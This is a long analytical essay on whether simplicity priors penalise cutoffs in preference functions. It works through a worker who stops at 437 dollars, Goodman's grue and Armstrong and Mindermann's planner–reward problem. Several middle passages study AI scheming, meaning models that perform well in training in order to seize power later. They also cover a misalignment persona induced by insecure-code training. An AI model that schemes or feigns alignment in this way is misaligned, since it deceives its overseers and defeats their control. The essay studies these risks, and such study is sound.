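Parfit also applies his criticism to single cutoffs. One of his imagined people cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later, so he would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months. Another cares greatly about people who live less than a mile from his home and little about anyone further away. Parfit objects that each draws an arbitrary line, and asks how it could matter whether a pain comes after 53 weeks or 52. He finds it easier to defend a concern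 that declines steadily with distance in time, although describing that preference also requires a number for the rate of decline.

A cutoff at one year or one mile is hardly arbitrary if arbitrariness is measured in bits. If the receiver knows the unit, the numeral is 1, which takes one bit in gamma code. A cutoff at 437 days takes 17 bits. Parfit's question about neighbouring weeks is just as hard to answer for one year as for 437 days, so by "arbitrary" he must mean that the cutoff has no reason behind it, rather than that it lacks a short description.

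The two senses differ even more for a man who is indifferent to pain on ten unrelated dates in the next 1,024 days. He ignores pain on far fewer days than the man who ignores it every Tuesday, and Parfit could object to both preferences on the same grounds. But the ten dates take about 78 bits to specify, compared with 2.8 for Tuesday.

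## How much a penalty of ten or twenty bits matters

A penalty of ten bits divides a probability by 1,024, and one of twenty bits divides it by 1,048,576. In the worker's language, U1 takes 16 bits more than U0, which corresponds to prior odds of 65,536 to 1 against the cutoff at 437 dollars, about the same as the odds against sixteen heads in a row. An observer who accepts these odds and has only seen the worker below 437 dollars should be almost certain that this cutoff doesn't exist. It therefore seems wrong to call the penalty weak, though that depends on what one compares it with.

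### How many choices outweigh it

If the worker really has a cutoff at 437 dollars, each choice at or above that amount favours U1 by 2.54 bits on average, which is also the average loss from a misplaced choice. Four such choices offset the ten bits of the numeral, between six and seven offset all 16 bits, and about eight offset a 20-bit penalty. These choices usually fall on different days, because stopping ends the working day.

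Each stop above the cutoff favours U1 by 3.17 bits, and each decision to go on favours U0 by as much. A lead of three stops gives only 9.5 bits, so the observer needs a lead of four to overcome a ten-bit penalty. If U1 is true, the worker reaches that lead after five choices on average. If U0 is true, the chance that stops above a cutoff fixed in advance ever lead by four is (1/9)⁴, or one in 6,561. Without a penalty, a lead of one would be enough to favour the cutoff, and the chance of that happening under U0 is 1/9. A ten-bit penalty therefore prevents many false discoveries of a cutoff and hardly delays the discovery of a real one.

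Noisier choices provide less evidence. At an error rate of 0.3, a choice at or above c favours U1 by only 0.49 bits on average, so it takes about twenty of these choices to offset a ten-bit penalty. Choices below c don't offset any of the penalty, whatever the error rate.

A theorem that goes back to Solomonoff expresses the same idea as a limit on forecasting errors. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, state it for an observer who averages the forecasts of all hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the expected squared errors add up to at most ln(1/w), however many forecasts the observer makes. U1 takes 18 bits, so its weight is 2^−18 and the limit is 12.5. The numeral accounts for 6.9 of this. The limit doesn't determine when the errors occur, so an observer can forecast correctly for years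 and still be wrong on the first day that earnings reach 437 dollars.

### Ten bits in a long description

A realistic description of someone's preferences is much longer than U1. An arbitrary ranking of a hundred options takes about 525 bits, and one of a thousand options about 8,530. A ten-bit numeral would add 2% to the first and about 0.1% to the second.

The cutoff's share of the total length doesn't affect the odds between two hypotheses that contain the same ranking of a thousand options when only one has a cutoff. The 8,530 bits for the ranking cancel, and the ten bits for the cutoff make that hypothesis 1,024 times less probable. The share matters when the rankings also differ. An observer who can only estimate the length of each ranking to within 1%, or 85 bits, can't use a ten-bit cutoff to decide which hypothesis is simpler.

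Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses a comparison with the whole in discussing whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training only to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Many goals could motivate scheming, so training might find a simpler goal among them than among the goals of other well-performing systems. If training favours simplicity, that would make scheming more likely.

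*Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of Carlsmith's report that he also published separately, estimates the size of this advantage. Carlsmith points out that a capable system needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world anyway, so a goal only has to point to one of them. If there are 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), each can have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits for an average pointer. Carlsmith assumes that the simplest suitable non-scheming goal has a pointer of about average length, and that each bit takes one parameter (an adjustable number in a neural network). Choosing a simpler goal would then save at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion. At one parameter per bit, the worker's numeral would take ten parameters.

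Carlsmith calls this an intuition pump, doubts that one should rely on the picture of pointers, and expects the details to be tricky. Overall, he thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be very small. He guesses that the extra reasoning scheming requires outweighs it.

Fifty bits are a tiny share of a network, but they also correspond to odds of about 10^15 to 1. Which matters more depends on how training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that a simpler goal helps by leaving parameters free for other uses, and 50 free parameters in a trillion would hardly improve performance. But if training resembled a random draw in which each additional bit halves a goal's chances, 50 bits would be decisive. He mentions evidence that randomly chosen parameters tend to produce simple functions, though he hasn't examined it in depth. He doesn't assume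 that training selects networks in proportion to their simplicity. His estimate therefore supports a weak penalty only if simplicity helps by freeing parameters.

Later experiments show that small changes to a network can have large effects. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports training a language model with 7.6 billion parameters on mathematical word problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. With reinforcement learning, where the model receives a reward for correct answers, its accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, within five percentage points of what training all the parameters achieved. When the model instead learned by imitating worked solutions, adjusting 13 numbers raised its accuracy only to 83%. The 208 bits are enough to describe the improved model only for someone who already has the original network,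 just as a pointer is short only for someone who already has the concepts. The experiment also concerns arithmetic, so it doesn't measure how many bits it takes to describe a goal.

Two other experiments are closer to goals but involve larger changes. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 update, the smallest size of a standard method for adjusting networks, was enough to make a 14-billion-parameter model behave safely while keeping its ability to reason. A rank-1 update still has far more than 50 parameters. Morris and colleagues put the minimum for an eight-billion-parameter model at three million.

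*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code. With a rank-1 update, the model also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. With larger updates, it did so less and learned the narrow skill more precisely. One interpretation in the paper is that a small update has no room for a new skill, so training uses a bad persona that the model already contains. If so, a shortage of parameters can affect which motivation a network acquires. But the researchers created this shortage themselves, and smaller models didn't show the effect.

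*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a later forum post, notes that arguments of this kind usually cover only the simplicity of the goal. It suggests that a single general motivation may need fewer parameters than a patchwork of motivations for different situations. This is closer to comparing one rule with a many-switch gerrymander than to comparing two pointers.

### The probability of a switch somewhere

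The penalty on each cutoff is a poor guide to the probability that there is a cutoff at all. Carlsmith gives the example of a murder in a town of a thousand people who are all equally likely to be guilty. Naming the murderer takes about ten bits, but the hypothesis that the murderer is a man takes only one, because half the town are men.

To calculate the total for the worker, suppose that an observer gives the hypothesis "there is one switch" a prior probability of 1/8 and U0 the remaining 7/8. The observer spreads the 1/8 evenly over the 1,024 possible cutoffs, so each gets 1/8,192 and takes 13 bits. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the observer can find out the worker's preference at each level without error. If the worker prefers to go on at every level from 0 to 511 dollars, this rules out half the cutoffs. The other half have a total prior probability of 1/16, and U0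 has 14/16. The probability of a switch higher up is therefore

(1/16) / (1/16 + 14/16) = 1/15.

| Levels seen without a switch | Cutoffs left | Probability of each | Probability of a switch higher up |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,024 | 1/8,192 | 1/8 |
| 0 to 255 | 768 | 1/7,936 | 3/31 |
| 0 to 511 | 512 | 1/7,680 | 1/15 |
| 0 to 767 | 256 | 1/7,424 | 1/29 |
| 0 to 1,022 | 1 | 1/7,169 | 1/7,169 |

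Halfway through the range, the odds against any particular remaining cutoff are still several thousand to one, but the odds against a switch somewhere are only 14 to 1. The observer can be nearly certain that there is no switch at the next dollar, but much less certain that there is none in the rest of the range.

The same sum works with the code lengths from the worker's language, where each of the 1,024 cutoffs takes 16 bits more than U0. Adding up their weights cancels the ten bits of the numeral, which leaves a penalty of six bits, or odds of 64 to 1 against the whole group. The six bits encode the comparison, the variable and the reversal. The arbitrariness of the number doesn't make a switch less probable overall, because every switch has to be at some number.

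### Picking one hypothesis or averaging over all

*On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* describes how MDL differs from a Bayesian average. The average combines all hypotheses, each weighted by its prior probability times how well it predicted the data, while MDL uses only the hypothesis for which this product is largest. In the example with the prior of 1/8, that hypothesis is U0, which is 12.8 bits shorter than any rival with a cutoff. An observer who forecasts from U0 alone expects no switch anywhere, while the Bayesian average gives a switch a probability of 1/15. For the next dollar, the two forecasts differ by only 1/7,680.

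Poland and Hutter give an example with one-switch hypotheses in which MDL does much worse. Their class contains U0, the true hypothesis, in which the worker never switches, and 1,023 hypotheses that each switch permanently from 1 to 0 at a different place. Each of the 1,024 hypotheses has a prior probability of 1/1,024. The observer forecasts by comparing the shortest description of the sequence so far followed by a 1 with the shortest description of it followed by a 0. At each of the 1,023 places for a switch, some hypothesis fits a 1 and another of equal weight fits a 0, so the observer gives both a probability of 1/2.

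The Bayesian average includes the many hypotheses that predict a 1 as well as the only one that predicts a 0, so it gives the 0 a probability of 1/1,024 at first. This probability rises as the number of remaining hypotheses falls, and reaches 1/2 only at the last place. The squared errors, summed over both symbols and all places, are about 1.3 for the average and 511.5 for MDL.

In general, Poland and Hutter prove a limit of 1/w + ln(1/w) for this version of MDL, which is exponentially larger than the limit of ln(1/w) for the average. The MDL limit is still small when the truth has a high prior probability. It is about 1.3 if U0 has a weight of 7/8. MDL fails in their example because U0 has no advantage over any single cutoff. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* therefore recommends some care in choosing the hypotheses and their prior.

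The contrast remains with a universal language. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) studies forecasts based only on the shortest program, whereas Solomonoff's prior uses all programs. For computable sequences, he could show fast convergence only for the symbols that occur, and the forecasts can converge slowly for other symbols, such as a switch that never comes.

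The debate about AI goals contains a similar choice. Carlsmith's estimate compares the simplest goal of each kind, though he mentions counting the goals of each kind as another way to approximate their total probability. The post on behavioral selection recommends sampling predictions from a posterior distribution over motivations, which also reflects the prior, instead of choosing the motivation that training favours most. But the number of goals alone doesn't determine their total probability. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects the inference from a larger number of possible schemers to a high probability of scheming. The worker's 512 cutoffs likewise add up to 1/16 only because the prior gives each of them 1/8,192.

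### What an unbroken record does to many switches

If an observer sees the lower half of the range and finds no switch, the one-switch hypotheses lose half their total weight, or one bit. Hypotheses with k switches fit the record only if all k lie in the upper half. If the observer gives all sets of k places the same probability and k is small, each switch has about a 1/2 chance of lying there, almost independently of the others, so the whole class keeps about 2^−k of its weight. The loss is two bits for two switches, about ten for ten, and about 108 for a hundred. The last figure is slightly more than one bit per switch because each switch in the upper half leaves fewer places there for the others.

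This loss is separate from the prior penalty on having ten switches. If "one switch" and "ten switches" start out equally probable, one switch is about 500 times as probable after half the range has passed with no change. The whole difference comes from the record, since ten evenly scattered switches would almost certainly have produced at least one change by then.

The two effects can work together. Suppose the observer uses the gamma codewords for k + 1 as the prior over the number of switches and ignores the rest of the description. No switch then has a prior probability of 1/2, one switch 1/8 and exactly ten switches 1/128. After half the range without a change, the probability that a switch is still to come has fallen from about 1/2 to 17%. A single switch accounts for more than three fifths of that 17%, while exactly ten switches have a probability of about one in 80,000.

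After a long unbroken record, an observer can therefore largely dismiss a gerrymandered function with many switches, but not one with a single late switch. This is less clear from the penalties on individual functions, because a function with one late cutoff also looks very improbable on its own.

### When cutoffs are not evenly spread

These figures assume that the prior is spread evenly. If a share q of the prior for each switch lies above the highest level seen, one switch loses log₂(1/q) bits, and k independent switches lose k times as much. If higher cutoffs are more likely, so that three quarters of the prior lies above 511 dollars, one switch loses 0.4 bits over the first half of the range and ten lose about four. If only a quarter lies above 511 dollars, one switch loses two bits and ten lose twenty.

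In an extreme case, the observer is sure that nobody stops before earning 512 dollars. The first half of the range then provides no evidence about switches, and the probability of a switch stays at 1/8. This assumption may fit a worker with a daily target better than the even spread does, since very low targets would make little sense.

Switches also lose less when they occur together, so ten switches are easy to dismiss only if they are scattered. If all ten lie within a single 50-dollar stretch, and the observer considers every position of the stretch equally likely, the stretch lies entirely in the upper half with probability 463/975. The class then loses only 1.1 bits, almost the same as with a single switch.

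A regular pattern, such as a preference for every seventh day off, can have a short description, but a single week in which the worker wants to work every day refutes this one. Only a version that begins later would survive, and its description needs a number for the starting day, which is again a single arbitrary cutoff.

### Cutoffs without an upper limit

Without an upper limit, the weights cannot be spread evenly over all cutoffs, and the probability of a late switch depends on how fast the weights decline under the chosen code. For example, if the worker has preferred to go on at every level up to 32,767 dollars, the weight left for cutoffs of 32,768 (2^15) dollars or more depends strongly on the code.

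In gamma code, the numbers with d binary digits have a total weight of 2^−d. The cutoffs from 2^15 upwards have at least 16 digits, so their weights add up to 2^−15. Delta code gives all the numbers with d digits together the weight that gamma code gives to the single number d. The cutoffs from 2^15 upwards therefore have the same total weight in delta code as the numbers from 16 upwards have in gamma code, which is 2^−4. A third code writes the number of digits in delta code instead of gamma code.

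| Code | Weight left from 32,768 upwards | Probability of a later switch, starting from 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 2^−15 | 1 in 229,377 |
| Delta | 2^−4 | 1 in 113 |
| Number of digits in delta code | 7/32 | 1 in 33 |

The codeword for 32,768 takes 31 bits in gamma code and 24 in delta code, a difference of seven, but the total weights differ by eleven bits. Two codes that impose similar penalties on each cutoff can therefore give very different forecasts of whether the worker will ever switch.

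Under Solomonoff's prior, a cutoff l has a weight of 2^−K(l), up to a constant factor. The total weight beyond n shrinks towards zero as n grows, but more slowly than any computable function that falls to zero, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, the function 1/log₂ log₂ n falls so slowly that it reaches 2^−100 only at n = 2^(2^(2^100)). A short program can print that number given the number 100, which takes 11 bits in delta code. The number's weight is therefore at least 2^−11 times a constant, and the total weight beyond any smaller n is at least as large.

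The same argument works for any computable function f that falls steadily to zero. A program can search for the first number at which f is at most 2^−j, using a fixed part and a description of j that takes at most about 2 log₂ j bits plus a constant. The total weight from that number upwards is therefore at least about 1/j², up to a constant factor. Between that number and the first one at which f is at most 2^−(j + 1), f stays at or below 2^−j, and the total weight is still at least about 1/(j + 1)², up to the same factor. The ratio of the total weight to f therefore grows without limit.

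*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reports that forecasts from Solomonoff's prior also converge for an unlimited future, not only for the next symbol. If the worker never switches, an observer using this prior will eventually become nearly certain that the worker never will. But no computable function that falls to zero is an upper bound on the observer's remaining doubt.

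## How the choice of language and of planner changes the count

The 16-bit difference between U0 and U1 depends on two choices the observer made before counting. One is the language, which has a basic expression for "prefers working" but needs a numeral for 437. The other is the assumption that the worker acts on the preference, apart from random errors in one choice out of ten. Changing the language or the assumption can remove or reverse the difference, even though the worker behaves as before.

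### Grue and worp

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle about the choice of language in 1955. An object is grue if someone observes it before some future time T and it is green, or if nobody observes it before T and it is blue. It is bleen if the colours are the other way round. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. Past observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first seen after T.

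Whether green and blue or grue and bleen look simpler depends on which pair of words a speaker starts with. The definition of grue mentions a time T when it is written in terms of green and blue, but someone who grew up with the words grue and bleen would need T to define green. For this speaker, an object is green if it is grue and first observed before T, or bleen and not observed before T.

The same trick works for preferences. Let "worping" mean going on below 437 dollars and stopping from 437 on, and let "storking" mean the opposite. A worker with the preference U1 then simply prefers worping at every level. Under U0, the worker prefers worping below 437 dollars and storking from 437 on, so now U0 is the hypothesis with a cutoff. If the worker's language keeps its codewords but uses them for worping and storking, the lengths are:

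| Preference function | Bits with "working" as the basic word | Bits with "worping" as the basic word |
|---|---|---|
| U0, no cutoff | 2 | 18 |
| U1, cutoff at 437 | 18 | 2 |
| One cutoff, at 600 | 18 | 27 |
| Ten unrelated cutoffs, none at 437 | 90 | 97 |

The prior odds are 65,536 to 1 against the cutoff at 437 dollars in the first language and 65,536 to 1 in favour of it in the second. But the second language favours only this cutoff. Describing a worker who stops at 600 dollars now takes two switches, one to add the cutoff at 600 and one to undo the cutoff at 437. The preference with ten unrelated cutoffs is still 79 bits longer than U0, because a single odd word can add or remove only one switch.

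*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives a similar example with programs. A two-line Python program prints zeros forever, and a longer one prints ten zeros and then ones. The endless zeros are simpler on a "natural" universal machine, but the sequence with the switch is simpler on a "gruesome" one, which has different basic operations. Neth concludes that Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to expect another zero unless someone can justify the choice of machine.

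### Attempts to pick the right language

One reply is that it takes less information to observe working than worping. A camera shows whether the worker is working, but an observer also has to know the day's earnings to tell whether the worker is worping. A device could reverse this by lighting a lamp whenever the worker worps, since a person who saw only the lamp would need the earnings to tell whether the worker was working. But the device needs an earnings meter and a part set to 437, and the camera doesn't need either. This difference is physical, so renaming things doesn't remove it.

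This is a good reason to describe the worker's actions in terms of working, but a weaker reason to describe the worker's motives that way. Suppose a loan instalment of 437 dollars is due every day, and the worker wants to work until it is covered. "The instalment is still unpaid" is an ordinary phrase, but it applies only while earnings are below 437 dollars, just as a twisted word would. The preference then has a short description in the worker's own terms and a longer one in terms of earnings.

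Another reply is that good words refer to natural kinds, groups of things that share some underlying cause. An emerald's colour depends on its composition, not on when people first look at it, so green is a better basis for prediction than grue. By this standard, worping is a bad word if nothing happens at 437 dollars and a reasonable one if an instalment falls due there. An observer can't tell which is true from the word's length. The reply can therefore justify a language only by using knowledge about the worker that the bit count was supposed to make unnecessary.

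Goodman's own answer was entrenchment, meaning that people have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in hardly any. An observer could turn this into a code by giving frequently used words short codewords. A word that occurs in one past prediction out of a million would then take about 20 bits. Worping would add many bits under this code, but the penalty would depend on past experience. If people had often predicted behaviour correctly with cutoffs, a cutoff would add few bits. Entrenchment also favours people's existing vocabulary, even if it leads to wrong predictions about an unfamiliar case.

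A more technical approach is to agree on a single machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes Kolmogorov's use of Turing machines as an answer to the subjective choice of language, and suggests thinking of a computer's assembly language as one such machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point" machine, which people would choose because they expect others to choose it too. Everyone could still write programs in their favourite language, as long as they counted the bits in the interpreter that translates it for the common machine. If "working" is basic on that machine, a worp speaker has to include the definition of worping, with its numeral for 437, so U1 no longer has a short program.

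The agreement prevents anyone from hiding a cutoff in a definition, but it doesn't show that the common machine is the right one. People who all spoke of worping could agree on a machine with that word built in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point about requiring a short interpreter, since the choice of language then becomes a choice of reference machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) compares how different authors have chosen the machine. It quotes a textbook definition that calls the choice usually irrelevant, because most inequalities in the theory hold only up to an additive constant.

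### Why the invariance theorem doesn't protect a small gap

The invariance theorem limits how much a description's length can change between two universal machines, and the same reasoning applies to the two small languages. Suppose that no preference function's length differs by more than b bits between languages A and B, and that U1 is G bits longer than U0 in A. Moving to B can shorten U1 by b bits and lengthen U0 by b bits, so

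L_B(U1) − L_B(U0) ≥ G − 2b.

The order of the two hypotheses is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if G is more than 2b. For the languages based on working and worping, G and b are both 16, so the bound is −16. The table shows this worst case, where U1 is 16 bits shorter than U0 in the second language.

Real programming languages can differ by much more. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with a constant that bounds the difference between LISP and Python. It also notes that some universal machines don't satisfy the theorem, such as one that reads its programs in unary, as a row of ones, which makes even short programs enormously long. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov, who supposed that "reasonable" choices would lead to estimates that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands.

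If b is 200, only gaps above 400 bits are sure to survive a change of language. The ten bits for a numeral, the 16 for the worker's whole cutoff and a penalty of 20 bits are all far below that. A gap of a thousand bits is safer, because changing languages can reverse it only if the two languages differ by at least 500 bits on some description. Among the worker's possible preferences, only those with almost no pattern are a thousand bits longer than U0. A preference with a hundred unrelated cutoffs is only 484 bits longer.

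Sterkenburg explains that the theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. For any two fixed machines, the complexity per symbol becomes the same on both as sequences get longer. But if we choose the machines after fixing a sequence, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything". Someone who wants to know whether a particular worker has a cutoff is in the second situation.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls grue a "small-n effect", because taking grue and bleen as basic adds only a constant to the length of a hypothesis, and that constant matters less as learning problems become more complicated. This is a good answer for problems that involve thousands of bits, but the constant can matter for a problem as small as a single cutoff.

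A construction from online discussions of AI alignment shows that a small change of machine can give any preference function f a probability close to 1. Given a universal machine U, the new machine checks whether its input begins with ten zeros. If it does, the machine runs U on the rest of the input, and otherwise it prints f. The new machine is also universal, because it can run any program for U with ten zeros in front. The shortest program for f is now a single 1. Random coin tosses begin with ten zeros only once in 1,024 times, so f has a probability of at least 1,023/1,024. Requiring more zeros can bring that probability arbitrarily close to 1.

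The discussion was about how likely training is to give an AI system a dangerous value function. The new machine makes a dangerous value function almost certain if f is dangerous, but gives all dangerous ones together a probability of at most 1/1,024 if f is harmless. Considering only functions that pass some test in training doesn't help, as long as both dangerous and harmless ones pass. A simplicity prior therefore gives no meaningful estimate of this probability until someone justifies the choice of machine, for example by showing that it matches what training favours.

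More data can correct a bad choice of language, but only if the worker makes choices at or above 437 dollars. Neth explains that any two Solomonoff priors almost surely converge as the data grow, but that this doesn't remove the worry about the short run.

Neth adds that the convergence result doesn't carry over to computable approximations. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. The two can then disagree forever, and shared evidence may increase their disagreement. Since nobody can compute the exact prior, an observer has to use an approximation and so can't rely on the general proof of convergence.

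The choice of machine can matter even more when the observer also acts. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, switching machines changes the number of errors in forecasting a computable sequence only by a constant. But there is no such result for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions, and a bad machine can have drastic consequences. For example, an employer who is sure that the worker wants to stop at 437 dollars might never offer another job above that amount, and so never discover the mistake.

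### Dollars and euros

Changing the currency is a less artificial way to change the language. In the code with short codewords for multiples of 100 dollars, a cutoff at 500 dollars takes 4.3 bits and one at 437 dollars takes 11.0. If a euro costs 1.0925 dollars, then 437 dollars is exactly 400 euros and 500 dollars is about 457.67 euros. In a code with short codewords for multiples of 100 euros instead, the cutoff at 437 dollars takes 4.2 bits and the one at 500 dollars takes 10.9.

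Converting the cutoff to euros doesn't change the length of the plain ten-bit numeral if we convert the range and the grid width too. The currency matters only when the code gives shorter codewords to round or small numbers.

A code can also allow both currencies and use one bit to specify which one applies. Both cutoffs then take just over five bits, provided the receiver knows the exchange rate. If the rate could be any multiple of 0.0001 up to 2, stating it takes 14.3 bits, more than using a round number saves. An observer who tries eight units to find one that makes the cutoff a round number should add three bits for naming the unit. Whether a cutoff of 400 euros is plausible depends on whether the worker thinks in euros, which the observer may be able to find out.

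### The cutoff in the planner

Even with an agreed language, it is unclear whether the number 437 is part of the worker's preferences. The worker may want to stop at 437 dollars, or may want to go on but be too tired by then.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this problem in general. A person has a reward function R, which is a preference function with numerical values, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. Its result is a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

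p(R) = policy.

The observer tries to infer p and R from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy, so further observations can't help. They show that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for each policy some planner produces it whatever the reward is.

One might hope that such planners are too complicated to be credible, but three of these strange pairs have very short descriptions once the policy is available. Applied to a worker who goes on below 437 dollars and stops from then on, they are:

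- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the worker's policy whatever the reward. This worker doesn't want anything.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This worker is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. This worker hates everything they do and always chooses the worst.

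Any pair that produces the policy contains enough information to compute it, so the policy can't be much longer than the simplest pair. In any language that expresses a few basic operations briefly, such as changing a sign or finding a maximum, the three strange pairs are only slightly longer than the policy, so they are among the simplest pairs. If a pair (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and the planner pursues the opposite of what they want. Reversing both takes only a short instruction, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a reward function from its negative.

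Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the strange ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is and why, for example why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and centuries of work haven't produced a simple method for separating goals from biases.

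This part is a conjecture and is less convincing than the rest. If people's behaviour really does come from goals and biases, a pair can contain a lot of information and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. The same argument would also seem to imply that physicists can't use simplicity to find the right laws and initial conditions. But a physicist who only wants to predict events doesn't need to separate the laws from the initial conditions, whereas someone who wants to help the worker has to know which part of the policy is a preference.

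The worker's case doesn't depend on the conjecture. We can describe planners in the worker's language by replacing "prefers working" and "prefers stopping" with "acts on the preference" and "acts against it". A rule without a cutoff still takes 2 bits and a rule with one takes 18. Leaving out random errors, four short pairs produce the worker's policy:

| Planner | Preference | Preference at 500 dollars | Bits |
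|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts on the preference | Work below 437, stop from 437 on | Stop | 2 + 18 = 20 |
| Acts on it below 437, against it from 437 on | Always work | Work | 18 + 2 = 20 |
| Acts against it below 437, on it from 437 on | Always stop | Stop | 18 + 2 = 20 |
| Always acts against the preference | Stop below 437, work from 437 on | Work | 2 + 18 = 20 |

The tired worker is in the second row. Moving the numeral from the preference to the planner doesn't change the total, so these descriptions give no reason to think the worker has a cutoff preference. At 500 dollars, two of the four pairs imply that the worker wants to stop, and two imply that the worker wants to continue. Longer pairs don't break the tie, because each has a counterpart of equal length with both parts reversed. Stating the policy directly, without any planner or preference, takes only 18 bits.

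If the worker may also become unable to follow the preference at 437, stops from 437 on fit U0 as well as they fit U1. The earlier counts avoided this problem by fixing the planner in advance.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of their argument still work if the measure includes running time as well as length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because some of the strange pairs have an extremely simple planner and others have an extremely simple reward.

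### What can show where the cutoff belongs

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, assumptions about the reward or the planner that observations of behaviour can't establish. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others act irrationally, and often agree in these judgments. People must therefore share some assumptions beyond simplicity.

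The exact meaning of such an assumption affects the result. Suppose the observer assumes that the worker acts on the preference most of the time. If this means for most of the 1,024 levels, only the first and third rows remain, and the observer can be certain that the worker wants to stop at 500 dollars. It could instead mean in most of the decisions the worker actually makes. With standard jobs that pay 23 dollars, the worker decides 18 times to go on and then stops at 437 dollars. Only the first two rows fit in that case, so the observer can't rule out the tired worker.

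An observer could also examine how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls in a poker game with Bob, either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If she calls because her cards are strong, she probably wants the money. If she calls because Bob's confidence suggests that he has the better hand, she probably wants to lose. An observer who could read her decision procedure could tell which she wants, but only if they knew what the parts of the procedure meant, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

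*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from the premise that behaviour and simplicity aren't enough to infer rewards, and uses examples with known rewards to learn how rewards lead to behaviour. For the worker, one could study people who have agreed to earn as much as possible and see whether they also stop at around 437 dollars. If they do, this suggests fatigue or some other limit. This inference depends on the assumption that the worker's planner resembles theirs.

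Stronger assumptions about the planner allow stronger conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning which actions are best. If the learner is no-regret, meaning that its average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero, an observer can in general infer only the preferred action in each state. That would be enough to separate U0 from U1. If the learner is instead Boltzmann-rational, choosing better actions with higher probability according to a fixed formula, the paper also bounds the error in the estimated reward function. The bound depends on how often the learner visits each state. A worker who is always exhausted at 437 dollars may fit neither description, in which case the results would not apply.

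The cutoff could also be in the worker's beliefs. The worker might want to keep earning but believe, perhaps wrongly, that jobs beyond 437 dollars pay nothing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience without further restrictions. Sometimes the rewards are known well enough to infer the beliefs, as with a tennis server who gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Economists and computer scientists use different restrictions because they have different goals, so they can observe the same choices and put the cutoff in different places.

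*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that more of the same data can't show which action a person prefers when two possible worlds produce exactly the same records but the person prefers different actions in them. Any method that uses only the records gives the same answers, with the same probabilities, in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Reliable statements by the person, interventions or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can distinguish the two worlds.

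The simplest solution may be to ask the worker. Suppose the worker's answer about wanting to stop at 500 dollars is correct with probability 0.9. If the answer is "I wanted to go on", it favours the second row over the first by 3.17 bits, or odds of nine to one. Thousands of observed stops wouldn't have changed the odds between those two rows. The 0.9 is a normative assumption too, but people often have some idea of how far to trust such an answer. An experiment could also help. If the worker still stops at 437 dollars after a few well-paid jobs bring in that amount by mid-morning, fatigue is an unlikely explanation, though a mistaken belief about later pay remains possible.

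*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and uses Occam's razor against preference functions themselves. Theories of rational choice need both a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for each context. The paper proposes to replace these with one mechanism, a network that completes patterns it has learned from experience and social life. The worker's policy is two bits shorter when stated without a preference, but using fewer mechanisms doesn't guarantee fewer bits, because the network would also have to store something that makes the worker stop at 437. And if the worker has no underlying preference, the theory replaces the question of whether the worker would be better off with another job with the question of what the worker has learned to treat as appropriate.

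### Checking a claimed bit count

Anyone who reads that a cutoff adds some number of bits to a preference can check the claim as follows:

1. Find out which code the number comes from, including the range and the grid width, and whether someone fixed the code before seeing the choices.
2. Look for cutoffs hidden in definitions. If a basic word changes its application at 437 dollars, add the bits for defining it, unless the word has an independent use.
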